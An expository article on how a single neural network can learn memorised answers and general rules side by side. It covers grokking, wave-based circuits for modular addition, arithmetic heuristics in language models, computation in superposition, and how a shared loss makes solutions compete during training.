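# How one neural network learns several solutions at once, including memorisation and rules

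## What it means for one network to hold several solutions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function gives the right outputs on a collection of examples. It doesn't specify how the network should produce those outputs, and a single network can use several methods at once. A language model can turn "jump" into "jumped" by a pattern that fits thousands of English verbs, but no pattern leads from "go" to "went", so the model has to store that form. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) uses these verbs to point out that one architecture does both jobs, whereas biologists often assign reasoning and memory to separate mechanisms.

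A sub-solution is one way a network produces answers, possibly alongside others. Its circuit is the weights and activations that carry it out. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a given input. A memorising solution stores answers to particular training examples and doesn't help with new ones. A generalising solution uses structure in the data, so it also answers examples that were not in the training set.

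### Training on a loss

Take a task with a fixed list of possible answers. For each input the network computes one score per answer, the logit of that answer, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The usual loss on a training example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. It is close to zero when $p$ is close to 1 and grows without limit as $p$ falls towards 0. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the average loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step thousands or millions of times. Two ways of computing the same logits give the same loss, and training updates every weight using the gradient of that single loss, whichever sub-solution the weight is part of.

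Accuracy, a cruder measure, is the share of inputs for which the correct answer has the highest logit. Researchers train the network on part of the data and hold back the rest, then report training accuracy on the first part and test accuracy (or validation accuracy) on the second. Many training runs also include weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. In a common form, each step multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1, so a weight stays large only if the gradient of the loss keeps restoring it.

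A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit every training label, including random ones. Classical learning theory gave no reason to expect such a network to do well on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that successful image classifiers were overparameterised in this sense. They replaced all the labels in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A network with about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% training accuracy, though its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. Adding weight decay raised test accuracy only to 86.03%, so weight decay could not be the main reason training found a solution that generalises.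 *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the combination of a rich class of models and good performance on new data as a puzzle.

Zhang and colleagues also tested cases between true and fully random labels by giving each image a random label with some probability. Training examples with deliberately wrong or random labels are called label noise, and a network can fit them only by memorising them. The networks fitted every corrupted training set perfectly. Their test error rose steadily with the amount of noise, but reached the level of guessing only when the labels were close to fully random. At moderate noise, one network stored arbitrary labels and still classified new photographs well above chance.

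### A lookup table and a rule for addition modulo five

Modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*, has become the standard small test task. Its rule can be written down, which makes it easier to say what a generalising solution consists of than it is for photographs, where nobody can write down a rule. With *p* = 5 there are 25 possible questions, five of which are withheld for testing in the table below.

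| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | ? | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A lookup table with twenty entries and the addition rule both reach 100% training accuracy. The rule also answers the other five of the 25 questions correctly, but the table has no answer for them. Letting the table ignore the order of the numbers would not help, because the missing questions include both 2 + 3 and 3 + 2.

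A network can also contain both a lookup table and a rule. Suppose the lookup table adds 6 to the logit of the stored answer, the rule adds 4 to the logit of the correct sum, and one training example, 3 + 3, is wrongly labelled 4 instead of 1. Each cell lists the contributions to the logits of the answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Question | Lookup table | Rule | Total | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
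| 2 + 4, in training | 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 + 3, unseen | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 + 3, mislabelled as 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0, 0, 6 | 4 |

A network can use a lookup table and a rule together without a switch to choose between them. The last layer of a typical network multiplies the activation $h_i$ of each neuron by a weight $W_{ki}$ and sums the results, $z_k = \sum_i W_{ki} h_i$. If some neurons implement the lookup table and others the rule, that sum is the lookup table's logits plus the rule's. On 2 + 4, the lookup table alone would give the correct answer a probability of 0.990 and the rule alone 0.932; together they give 0.9998. Having both therefore lowers the loss further, although either alone would be enough for full accuracy. On 3 + 3, the two favour different answers, and the network gives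 the wrong label a probability of about 0.87.

The circuits in real networks are rarely this separate. One neuron can take part in both circuits, and a circuit that stores answers may also add arbitrary scores on unseen questions. If those scores are larger than the rule's contribution, the network answers wrongly even though it contains a correct rule.

Language models can also use in-context learning, working out the answer from examples in the input without any change to their weights. For example, if a prompt lists several made-up words with their made-up plurals, a model may supply the plural of the next word.

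### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in the blanks in tables of operations modulo 97. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so it had to infer any order or structure from the equations. In their best-known run, the operation was division and half of the table was used as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, but test accuracy hardly moved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. Grokking is their name for a rise in accuracy on unseen examples that comes long after training accuracy is near perfect.

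The delay depends on the data. With large training sets the two curves rose more or less together, and the long gap appeared when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise. When the task was composing permutations of five objects and the training set was around 25–30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. For the operation $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, the networks memorised the training set but did not generalise within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

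Liu, Michaud and Tegmark later induced grokking on images, language and molecules (*Omnigrok*, 2022). Miller, O'Neill and Bui found it in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023). Many explanations of grokking give weight decay a major role, but it cannot be strictly necessary, since Power and colleagues did not use it in their million-step run.

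### Coexistence, replacement and reuse

A late rise in test accuracy shows that a generalising solution has come to determine the answers, but not what happened to the memorising one. Both may persist, as in the modulo-five example, or the generalising solution may have replaced the memorising one. A third possibility is that one was built from parts of the other, in which case damage to the shared parts harms both.

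*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear case of one solution replacing another. A network received strings of thirty 1s and 0s and had to decide whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. At first it memorised its 1,200 training strings, using large weights on all thirty digits. By the time test accuracy was perfect, the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits had shrunk to almost nothing, and the network no longer stored the memorised answers. The reverse can also happen. Another network in the paper, trained on modular addition without weight decay, began to generalise and then switched to memorising.

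A much older dispute centred on reuse. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a small network that used a single set of connections to produce both regular and irregular English past tenses. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network got only about 67% of verbs right and made errors that children do not make, such as "ated". Pinker, later with Michael Ullman, argued that people use two separate mechanisms. In their account, people recall irregular forms such as "went" from a memory for words, and a rule adds the regular ending when they recall no such form.

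In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002), McClelland and Patterson answered that most irregular verbs are largely regular. "Kept" preserves the consonants of "keep" and adds a final *t*, as the regular pattern requires, and only its vowel is irregular. By their count, 177 of 181 irregular forms could draw on the connections that produce regular ones; "went" is one of the few that could not. The count is based on the forms of the verbs, so it shows how much a network could share, but not how much a particular trained network does share.

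Results from later networks settled the argument about performance in favour of a single network. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) took about 4,000 verbs, 168 of them irregular, set aside a fifth for development and testing, and trained a network on the rest. It produced the correct past tense for 99.9% of the regular and 97.6% of the irregular verbs in its training data. On unseen verbs it was correct for 98.9% of regulars and 28.6% of irregulars, and all its mistakes on irregular verbs were of the type "throwed". This is what one would expect from a rule combined with a store of exceptions. Kirov and Cotterell would not say whether the network contained two separable paths, because they could not interpret its internal computations.

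Children often say "went" first, then "goed", then "went" again. The 1986 network reproduced this sequence only because its makers changed the mix of verbs partway through training. *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) reports the same pattern in networks trained on fixed data. The networks learned a smooth curve, which served as the rule, with one stretch raised by 0.8 as the exception. On that stretch, their predictions rose to about 0.65 above the rule, fell to 0.43, and then recovered towards 0.8. The drop was deepest when exceptions were rare and almost absent when they made up 40% of the data, though one of the four curves tested produced practically no drop. A network can thus come to hold both a rule and an exception after a period in which the rule partly overrode the exception.

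### Finding a hidden sub-solution

The easiest way to tell candidate solutions apart is to test the network on inputs where they disagree. In the modulo-five example, these are the five unseen questions and the mislabelled 3 + 3. The solutions give the same answers to the other nineteen training questions. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, applied the same logic to GPT-J, an openly available language model. They invented adjectives and checked whether the model preferred to turn them into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. They then compared its choices with those of a rule-based program and a program that judges by similarity to stored words. For adjectives in *-able* and *-ish*, where English is regular, both programs matched GPT-J equally well. For *-ous*, the best version of the similarity program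 agreed with GPT-J in 70.3% of cases and the best version of the rule program in 65.7%. For *-ive*, the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A network can answer new questions by their similarity to stored examples, so success on unseen inputs does not by itself prove that it has a rule in the strict sense.

*Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of competing definitions, describes a related measure. An example's memorisation score is the probability that a network trained with the example gives its label, minus the probability that a network trained without it does. The mislabelled 3 + 3 would score close to 1. But 2 + 4 would score close to 0 if the network still learned the rule without that example, even though the lookup table holds an entry for it. The measure identifies examples that a network can fit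 only by storing them, and it misses stored answers that a rule also gives.

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace part of the network and record which behaviour suffers. Removing the lookup table from the modulo-five network would change the answer to 3 + 3 from 4 to 1 and leave the other answers as they were. In the past-tense debate, brain injuries served as natural ablations, and they show how the results can mislead. Ullman and colleagues described a patient who produced 69% of irregular past tenses but only 20% of regular ones, which looks like damage to a separate rule. McClelland and Patterson objected that the regular forms on the test ended in longer clusters of consonants and were harder to pronounce. In ten patients with a similar imbalance, the difference disappeared when the two lists were matched in difficulty, with scores of 26% on irregular verbs and 29% on regular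 ones. Ablations in artificial networks need the same control, because removing almost any part tends to hurt the harder questions first.

Some sub-solutions form a pattern across the whole weight matrix instead of sitting in a particular group of neurons. To study these, researchers use filtering. They rewrite the weights as a sum of simple components, keep some of them, and test what the network can still do. Waves are good components for modular addition because remainders run in a circle. Pearce and colleagues used waves to decompose the weights of a network trained on addition modulo 67 and found that its neurons used a few frequencies. They could then compute what the neurons of each frequency contributed to the logits. When nobody has worked out a task's rule, researchers have to guess which components to use.

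## Many small circuits working side by side

The rule that networks learn for modular addition is itself a sum of smaller solutions, one for each wave frequency in the weights. Each frequency adds to the logits a pattern that favours the correct sum. The patterns combine in the last layer, as the lookup table and the rule did in the modulo-five example.

### How waves add numbers

The numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding a number means turning by an angle, and a full turn leads back to 0. The frequency *k* sets the size of the turn, so the number *j* sits at the angle $\omega_k j$, where $\omega_k = 2\pi k/p$.

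He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with one layer of 512 neurons on all the sums modulo 23. In the trained network, each neuron's input weight for the number *j* followed a cosine wave, $\alpha\cos(\omega_k j+\phi)$. Its output weight for the answer *j* followed another wave of the same frequency, $\beta\cos(\omega_k j+\psi)$. The heights of the waves are α and β, and their phases, the angles by which they are shifted, are φ and ψ. In every neuron, ψ equalled 2φ. Both numbers being added pass through the same input weights, so each contributes a phase of φ, and the output phase is the sum of the two.

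A neuron adds the input weights for *x* and *y*, applies a fixed non-linear function and multiplies the result by its output weights. The trained network used the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with 0, but the algebra is easier with squaring. The sum of the two input waves is

$$\alpha\cos(\omega x+\phi)+\alpha\cos(\omega y+\phi)=2\alpha\cos\frac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\,\cos\left(\frac{\omega(x+y)}{2}+\phi\right)$$

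so *x* + *y* now appears inside a cosine. Squaring doubles the angle, and multiplying by the output wave gives the neuron's contribution to the logit of answer *j*:

$$\alpha^2\beta\cos^2\frac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\Big[\cos\omega(x+y-j)+2\cos(\omega j+2\phi)+\cos(\omega(x+y+j)+4\phi)\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets is largest when *j* is the correct answer. The other two are noise that depends on φ, and they cancel if the neurons of one frequency have evenly spread phases. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 120° and 240° are enough. Summing over all the frequencies leaves

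$$z_j \propto \sum_k \cos^2\frac{\omega_k(x-y)}{2}\,\cos\omega_k(x+y-j)$$

Arithmetic modulo 5 has only two different frequencies. For 2 + 3, an unseen question in the modulo-five example, they contribute as follows.

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.655 | 0.202 | −0.530 | −0.530 | 0.202 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.095 | −0.077 | 0.030 | 0.030 | −0.077 |
| Total | 0.750 | 0.125 | −0.500 | −0.500 | 0.125 |

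If the weights scale these totals up by 10, the correct answer, 0, gets a probability of 0.996. Frequency 1 contributes most of the correct answer's score here because the factor $\cos^2(\omega_k(x-y)/2)$ is small for frequency 2. For 2 + 4, frequency 2 contributes more, giving the correct answer 0.655 while frequency 1 gives it 0.095. For 2 + 3, the two wrong answers that score above zero, 1 and 4, are the doubles 3 + 3 and 2 + 2. With all frequencies present, the doubles of the two inputs are the only wrong answers that stand out, and they rise half as far above the rest as the correct answer does.

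Each frequency is a complete sub-solution because it ranks the correct answer first on its own, but its lead is small. Modulo 23, the nearest wrong answer scores 96% as high. To measure the benefit of combining frequencies, He et al. constructed networks from 128 such neurons. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and practically zero with all eleven. Spreading the phases evenly around the circle mattered as much. When they covered only a fifth of it, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from uniform guessing.

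They also checked the explanation by replacing the trained network's ReLU with other functions. With squaring or the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100%. With $x$ or $x^3$, it fell to about 4%, the level of random guessing. The derivation predicts this, because only functions with an even part, such as squaring, produce the term that peaks at the correct sum.

### How a frequency wins a neuron

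Any list of 23 weights is a sum of a constant and waves of eleven frequencies, so a neuron with random initial weights starts with a mixture of all of them. He and colleagues worked out how the mixture changes early in training, assuming squaring neurons and small initial weights. For each frequency in a neuron, let *D* be the misalignment $2\phi-\psi$. Then

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

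while *D* itself moves towards zero. A well-aligned wave grows in proportion to the product of its own heights, so one that starts twice as high grows four times as fast. The frequency with the largest initial waves and the smallest misalignment therefore pulls away and comes to dominate the neuron. When all frequencies start at the same height, He and colleagues proved that the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability.

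At this stage each frequency grows independently of the others, because its equations contain only its own heights and phases. The frequencies compete only in the sense that one outgrows the rest. The approximation breaks down once the weights are large enough for the network to make confident predictions. With ReLU, some of the dominant frequency's growth also spreads to its multiples.

Neurons start with different random weights, so different frequencies come to dominate them. In the network of 512 neurons, each of the eleven frequencies dominated at least one neuron, so the network had the full set it needed. Anyone who knows the dominant frequencies can also filter out the rest of the weights, including memorised errors.

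### Heuristics and waves in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that the models they studied used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or stored answers. For example, when Meta's Llama3-8B completes 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or the size of one of the numbers. Each raises the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest.

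About 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for the calculation. An automatic procedure matched 91% of them to at least one type of heuristic. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on the questions that heuristic applied to, and by less on other questions. The remaining heuristics could often still produce the answer.

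Questions that the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of heuristics did not cause the errors. On the questions it got wrong, though, these neurons raised the correct answer's logit by less. Nikankin and colleagues also examined copies of another language model, Pythia-6.9B, saved from steps 23,000 to 143,000 of its training. The heuristics built up gradually, and at every stage removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers found no earlier method that the heuristics had replaced.

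Four months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave a rival account of three similar models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that the models represent a number by its size and its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together form a shape they call a helix. To add two numbers, the model combines their helices into the helix of the sum, much as the small networks do in modular addition. Removing the helix from GPT-J's activations damaged addition about as much as removing the whole representation of the number. The helix explained some other tasks less well, including whole-number division.

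*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced the waves to individual neurons. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, in separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Removing these neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in the layer cut it only to 86%. For 18 + 4, the period-2 group indicates an even number and the period-10 group a number ending in 2, while the longer periods separate 22 from 12 and 32. A short period cannot identify the answer alone, unlike a frequency in the modulo-23 network. Removing the two period-2 neurons shifted probability to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

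This removes much of the conflict between the two accounts. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 2 looks like a heuristic when examined alone, but like part of an addition rule when examined with its group. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 fits the wave account less well. Feucht and colleagues also studied only addition, in one model. Their results show that some of the heuristics form an organised rule, but don't establish that all of them do.

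The same 28 neurons, or subsets of them, also handle questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a core of heuristic neurons in three Llama models that was used for symbolic sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They inferred that the failures came from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format. But the copied activations may already contain the answer, so the test does not show where the failed calculation first went wrong.

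Similar wave patterns in how language models represent numbers do not guarantee similar circuits. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports these patterns in many models, but only some training conditions also arranged the numbers so that a simple linear readout could separate them.

### More circuits than neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the language of a text. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains. This sharing of neurons is called superposition. It works because a feature can be a direction in the space of all the layer's activations. A layer of *D* neurons can fit only *D* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can fit grows exponentially with *D*. Features in nearly perpendicular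 directions interfere only slightly if few are active at once. Networks can store individual data points in the same way.

Storing a feature is easier than calculating with it. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) showed theoretically that one large network could contain many small ones, each doing an unrelated task, if only a few were active on any input. In this construction, several neurons in the large network represent each neuron of a small one, and the large network averages their values. If five neurons represent one small-network neuron and another active circuit disturbs one of the five, the average is off by only a fifth of the disturbance.

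In this construction the number of parameters sets the limit, and the number of neurons does not. Specifying a circuit takes some minimum amount of information, and the large network has to hold the information for all its circuits in its weights. Bushnaq and Mendel later added a note that some of their mathematics was wrong, because errors grew too much from layer to layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrected the construction. If the large network has *D* neurons per layer, each circuit has *d*, and at most *z* circuits are active at once, the maximum number of circuits is roughly

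$$T_{\max}\approx\frac{1}{z^2}\,\frac{D^2}{d^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. A layer of the large network has about $D^2$ weights and a layer of each circuit $d^2$, so with one active circuit the limit comes when the circuits' weights add up to the network's.

Noise makes the limit hard to reach. An active circuit's signals spill into inactive circuits that share its neurons, causing errors in the next layer. To stop these errors growing, an inactive circuit has to output exactly zero for small stray signals. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Linsefors and Bushnaq tested the idea by setting a network's weights by hand so that each circuit would rotate a pair of numbers through a fixed angle. A plain rotation turns a small error into another small error instead of zero, so they had to add an on-off switch to every circuit.

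With *D* = 1,000 and *d* = 4, giving each circuit its own neurons would allow 250 circuits, and the formula gives 62,500 for *z* = 1. In practice, fitting in even about 500 was difficult because errors overwhelmed the calculation within a few layers. Better error correction could raise the number. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed correction layers that let a network of width *D* imitate a logical circuit of width about $D^{1.5}$, if few of the circuit's signals are active at once. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a construction by Adler and Shavit gets close to $D^2$ by resetting the signals to clean on-off values after each stage.

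These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network of 50 ReLU neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 inputs, each of which was non-zero 2% of the time. With the usual squared-error loss, the network learned half of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. The network used five to seven neurons for each input, and each neuron helped process ten to twelve inputs.

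So the choice of loss can determine whether circuits share neurons. But the experiment used only one layer of neurons, so it could not show the errors that build up between layers. Researchers also cannot infer shared computation just from a layer having far fewer neurons than features. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that several different mechanisms are possible in such a layer.

Bushnaq reports early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, into independent parts. He rarely found more parts than there were neurons in a layer, and he doubts that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight. *Rotations in Superposition* speculates that a model may also need fewer circuits than its range of knowledge suggests. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so the same neurons could supply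 the answer to both.

### Language models as collections of shallow circuits

Bags of heuristics and circuits in superposition suggest a broader view, in which a language model is mainly a very large collection of circuits that each take only a few steps. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps a circuit can take in sequence during one pass through the model. Such a model could be highly capable without a central planning process. In the most optimistic version of this view, making a model safe would mostly mean finding and weakening its harmful circuits.

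A model with a trillion parameters cannot contain a quadrillion independent circuits, because its parameters limit how many it can have. Expecting that many would confuse storage with computation. Short circuits can produce long calculations when the output of one triggers the next. A language model extends such chains with every word it writes, because later passes can use the text so far and activations from earlier positions. Harmless circuits could therefore combine to produce harmful behaviour that checking each circuit separately would miss. A circuit's shallowness also doesn't show whether it implements a rule or stores memorised answers, since the complete rule for modular addition fits in one layer of neurons.

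Circuits can also be ranked, in a simple picture, by their complexity, which is the information needed to specify them, and by how much they reduce the error. In modular addition, a circuit that stores one answer is simple but helps with only one of the $p^2$ questions. A circuit for one frequency is roughly *p* times as complex, because its waves need a weight for every number, but it helps with all $p^2$ questions, so it is about *p* times as efficient. If training picks up simple circuits first, the network should memorise answers before it learns the rule. If someone gradually adds noise to the finished network's weights, the least efficient circuits, again the memorised answers, should fail first.

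The picture of many small circuits treats them as independent and either present or absent, but real circuits share weights and form gradually. The order in which a network learns circuits also depends on what it has already learned, not only on their complexity and usefulness. For example, a network can learn a pattern involving three inputs much faster if it has already learned one involving two of them, even though the three-input circuit is equally complex and useful either way.

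## How a shared loss makes solutions compete during training

Circuits in the same network affect each other during training even when they have no weights in common, because the loss depends only on the sum of their contributions to the logits. Take a question with two possible answers, and let *z* be the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. The correct answer then has probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$. If a memorising solution (the memory, for short) contributes *a* and a rule contributes *g*, so that $z=a+g$, both receive the same push:

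$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial g}=\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

This error signal equals the probability that the network assigns to the wrong answer. It is 0.5 when *z* is zero and shrinks as *z* grows, whether through *a* or *g*. Once the network has learned to answer an example through either memorisation or the rule, that example therefore does little to strengthen the other.

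With more than two answers, the error signal for the correct answer is 1 − *p*, where *p* is its probability. In the modulo-five example, an untrained network gives each answer to 2 + 4 a probability of 0.2, so the error signal is 0.8. The lookup table alone reduces the signal to about 0.01. Training on this question then strengthens the rule only about 1/80 as much as it did at first.

The lookup table helps the rule on the mislabelled example 3 + 3. The rule's answer, 1, counts as an error there, so the gradient pushes the logit for 1 down. The strength of that push is 0.93 with the rule alone but only 0.12 when the lookup table stores the wrong label, so training no longer has to distort the rule to fit the exception.

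### How a memory delays a rule

A rule often needs several parts that are useless separately. As an illustration, let the rule's contribution be a product, $g=uv$, where *u* and *v* stand for weights in two successive layers. The gradient for *u* is the error signal times *v*, and the gradient for *v* is the error signal times *u*, so neither grows quickly while both are small. The memory has only one part. If *u* and *v* start out equal,

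$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{1}{1+e^{z}},\qquad \frac{dg}{dt}=\frac{2g}{1+e^{z}}$$

Dividing one equation by the other removes the error signal and gives $dg/da=2g$. If *a* starts at 0 and *g* at 0.0001, then $g=0.0001\,e^{2a}$.

| Time | Memory, *a* | Rule, *g* | Error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| 150 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| 5,700 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.00002 |

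The rule reaches 1 after about 150 time units, compared with about 10 without the memory. The memory slows its own growth by the same factor as the rule's, but by then it has already fitted the example. The rule catches up only after about 5,700 time units, when the loss is tiny.

This illustration has a single training example. Suppose instead that *n* examples share the rule but each has its own memory. Every example contributes to the rule's gradient, but only one contributes to each memory's gradient, with a weight of 1/*n* in the average. The rule then reaches 1 after about 28 time units with two examples and 11 with ten, which is almost as fast as without any memory. Sharing can therefore protect a rule from the competition, so something else must explain why a network memorises first.

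In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, an online dialogue, the researchers Kaarel and Dmitry suggest that memorising one example takes roughly one weight. A general circuit needs many weights to work together, so it forms slowly at first and faster once it is partly built. Memorising can therefore dominate early training, but it doesn't always. In most of the modular-addition networks Dmitry studied with Nina Rimsky, test performance rose sharply well before training accuracy passed 50%.

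### A fast solution can be the wrong one

The shared error signal favours whatever the network learns quickly, whether or not it generalises. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect. In the simplest case, one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The common feature reduces the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly. In an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, light intensity was a more frequent cue than details such as whiskers, and the network didn't learn the details.

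In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a simplified, nearly linear network. They also trained a network of 500 neurons to separate two groups of points in a plane. When a small shift made it possible to separate the groups with a straight line, the network used only the points' horizontal position, even though this left its decision boundary very close to them. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this.

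Adding a penalty on large logits led the network to learn a curved boundary that used both directions. The penalty replaces weight decay in the loss. In the simplified theory, it stops the strength of one feature from affecting how the network learns another.

Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature works as well on new data as on the training data, the network is less likely to learn weaker features that would lead to overfitting.

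### Memorising labels or finding them in the context

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, tested how far the shared error signal can explain which solution a network learns. They created *K* items, each a random list of 63 numbers with a random label of +1 or −1. The network saw 100 labelled items, then saw one of them again without its label and had to supply the label. It could either store the labels of all *K* items in its weights or find the matching item in the sequence and copy its label. The second method is a form of in-context learning and also works for new items.

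The transformer had one attention layer, which compares the target with the other items and collects information from them, followed by a small ordinary network. With *K* far below 10,000, it memorised the labels and did not learn to use the context. With *K* far above 10,000, it did the reverse. The change was sharp, and near the threshold the result depended on the random initial weights.

A natural explanation is that the network runs out of room for the labels. But when Nguyen and Reddy trained the ordinary network on its own, it memorised up to 10,000 labels almost perfectly. They proposed that the two methods race, and built a simplified model of the race on two assumptions. One is independence: the ordinary network memorises, the attention layer finds matches, and their logits add. The other is that two numbers are enough to describe the attention layer, namely β, which sets how strongly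 it focuses on the match, and *w*, which sets how strongly it passes on the label. Early in training, for a sequence of *N* labelled items,

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta}-c_2w\right),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

Here $c_1$ is the average error signal that the memory leaves. It starts at about 0.5 and falls as the memory improves. The number $c_2$, between 0 and 1, also depends only on the memory. As in the illustration, each part of the matching circuit grows faster when the other is larger, and the memory slows both. The matching circuit barely affects the memory at first, because its contribution to the loss is of order 1/*N*. Once the circuit has formed, it slows further memorising, multiplying the rate by about $e^{-w}$.

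If *w* starts at zero and β at a small value $\beta_0$, in-context learning appears at the time *t* when

$$2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt' \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}$$

The left-hand side is the error signal that the matching circuit has received so far, and the right-hand side is the total it needs. If the memory improves fast enough, the accumulated signal never reaches that total and in-context learning never appears. In the two-part illustration, by contrast, the accumulated error signal equals *a*, which grows without limit, so the network always learns the rule eventually.

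To find the total for a real memory, Nguyen and Reddy trained the ordinary network separately on between 500 and 50,000 labels. The total was finite and grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$, so ten times as many labels left about five times as much error signal for the matching circuit. The threshold therefore depends on speed: below it, the network memorises the labels before the matching circuit has formed, while above it the circuit forms first, even though the network has enough room for the labels.

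### How well the predictions held up

The most exact test of the theory varied the sequence length, $N$. A longer sequence slows in-context learning, so it should take more labels to slow memorising by the same amount. The theory predicts that this threshold number of labels grows as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$, and the measured exponent in the full transformer was 1.41. The match is strong evidence because the 0.7 came from separate networks that only memorised.

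Nguyen and Reddy then removed the competition by generating new items at every step. The median time to learn the matching method grew in proportion to *N*, as predicted, and a two-layer transformer gave the same result. Some runs took far longer than most. In the theory, this happens because the factor $e^{-\beta_0}$ turns small differences in the initial weights into large differences in learning time.

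The theory predicts that, near the threshold, the matching circuit either forms early or never forms because the memory takes away most of the error signal. About 250 runs near the threshold showed this pattern. The circuit formed late in only a few of them, though training lasted up to 450,000 steps.

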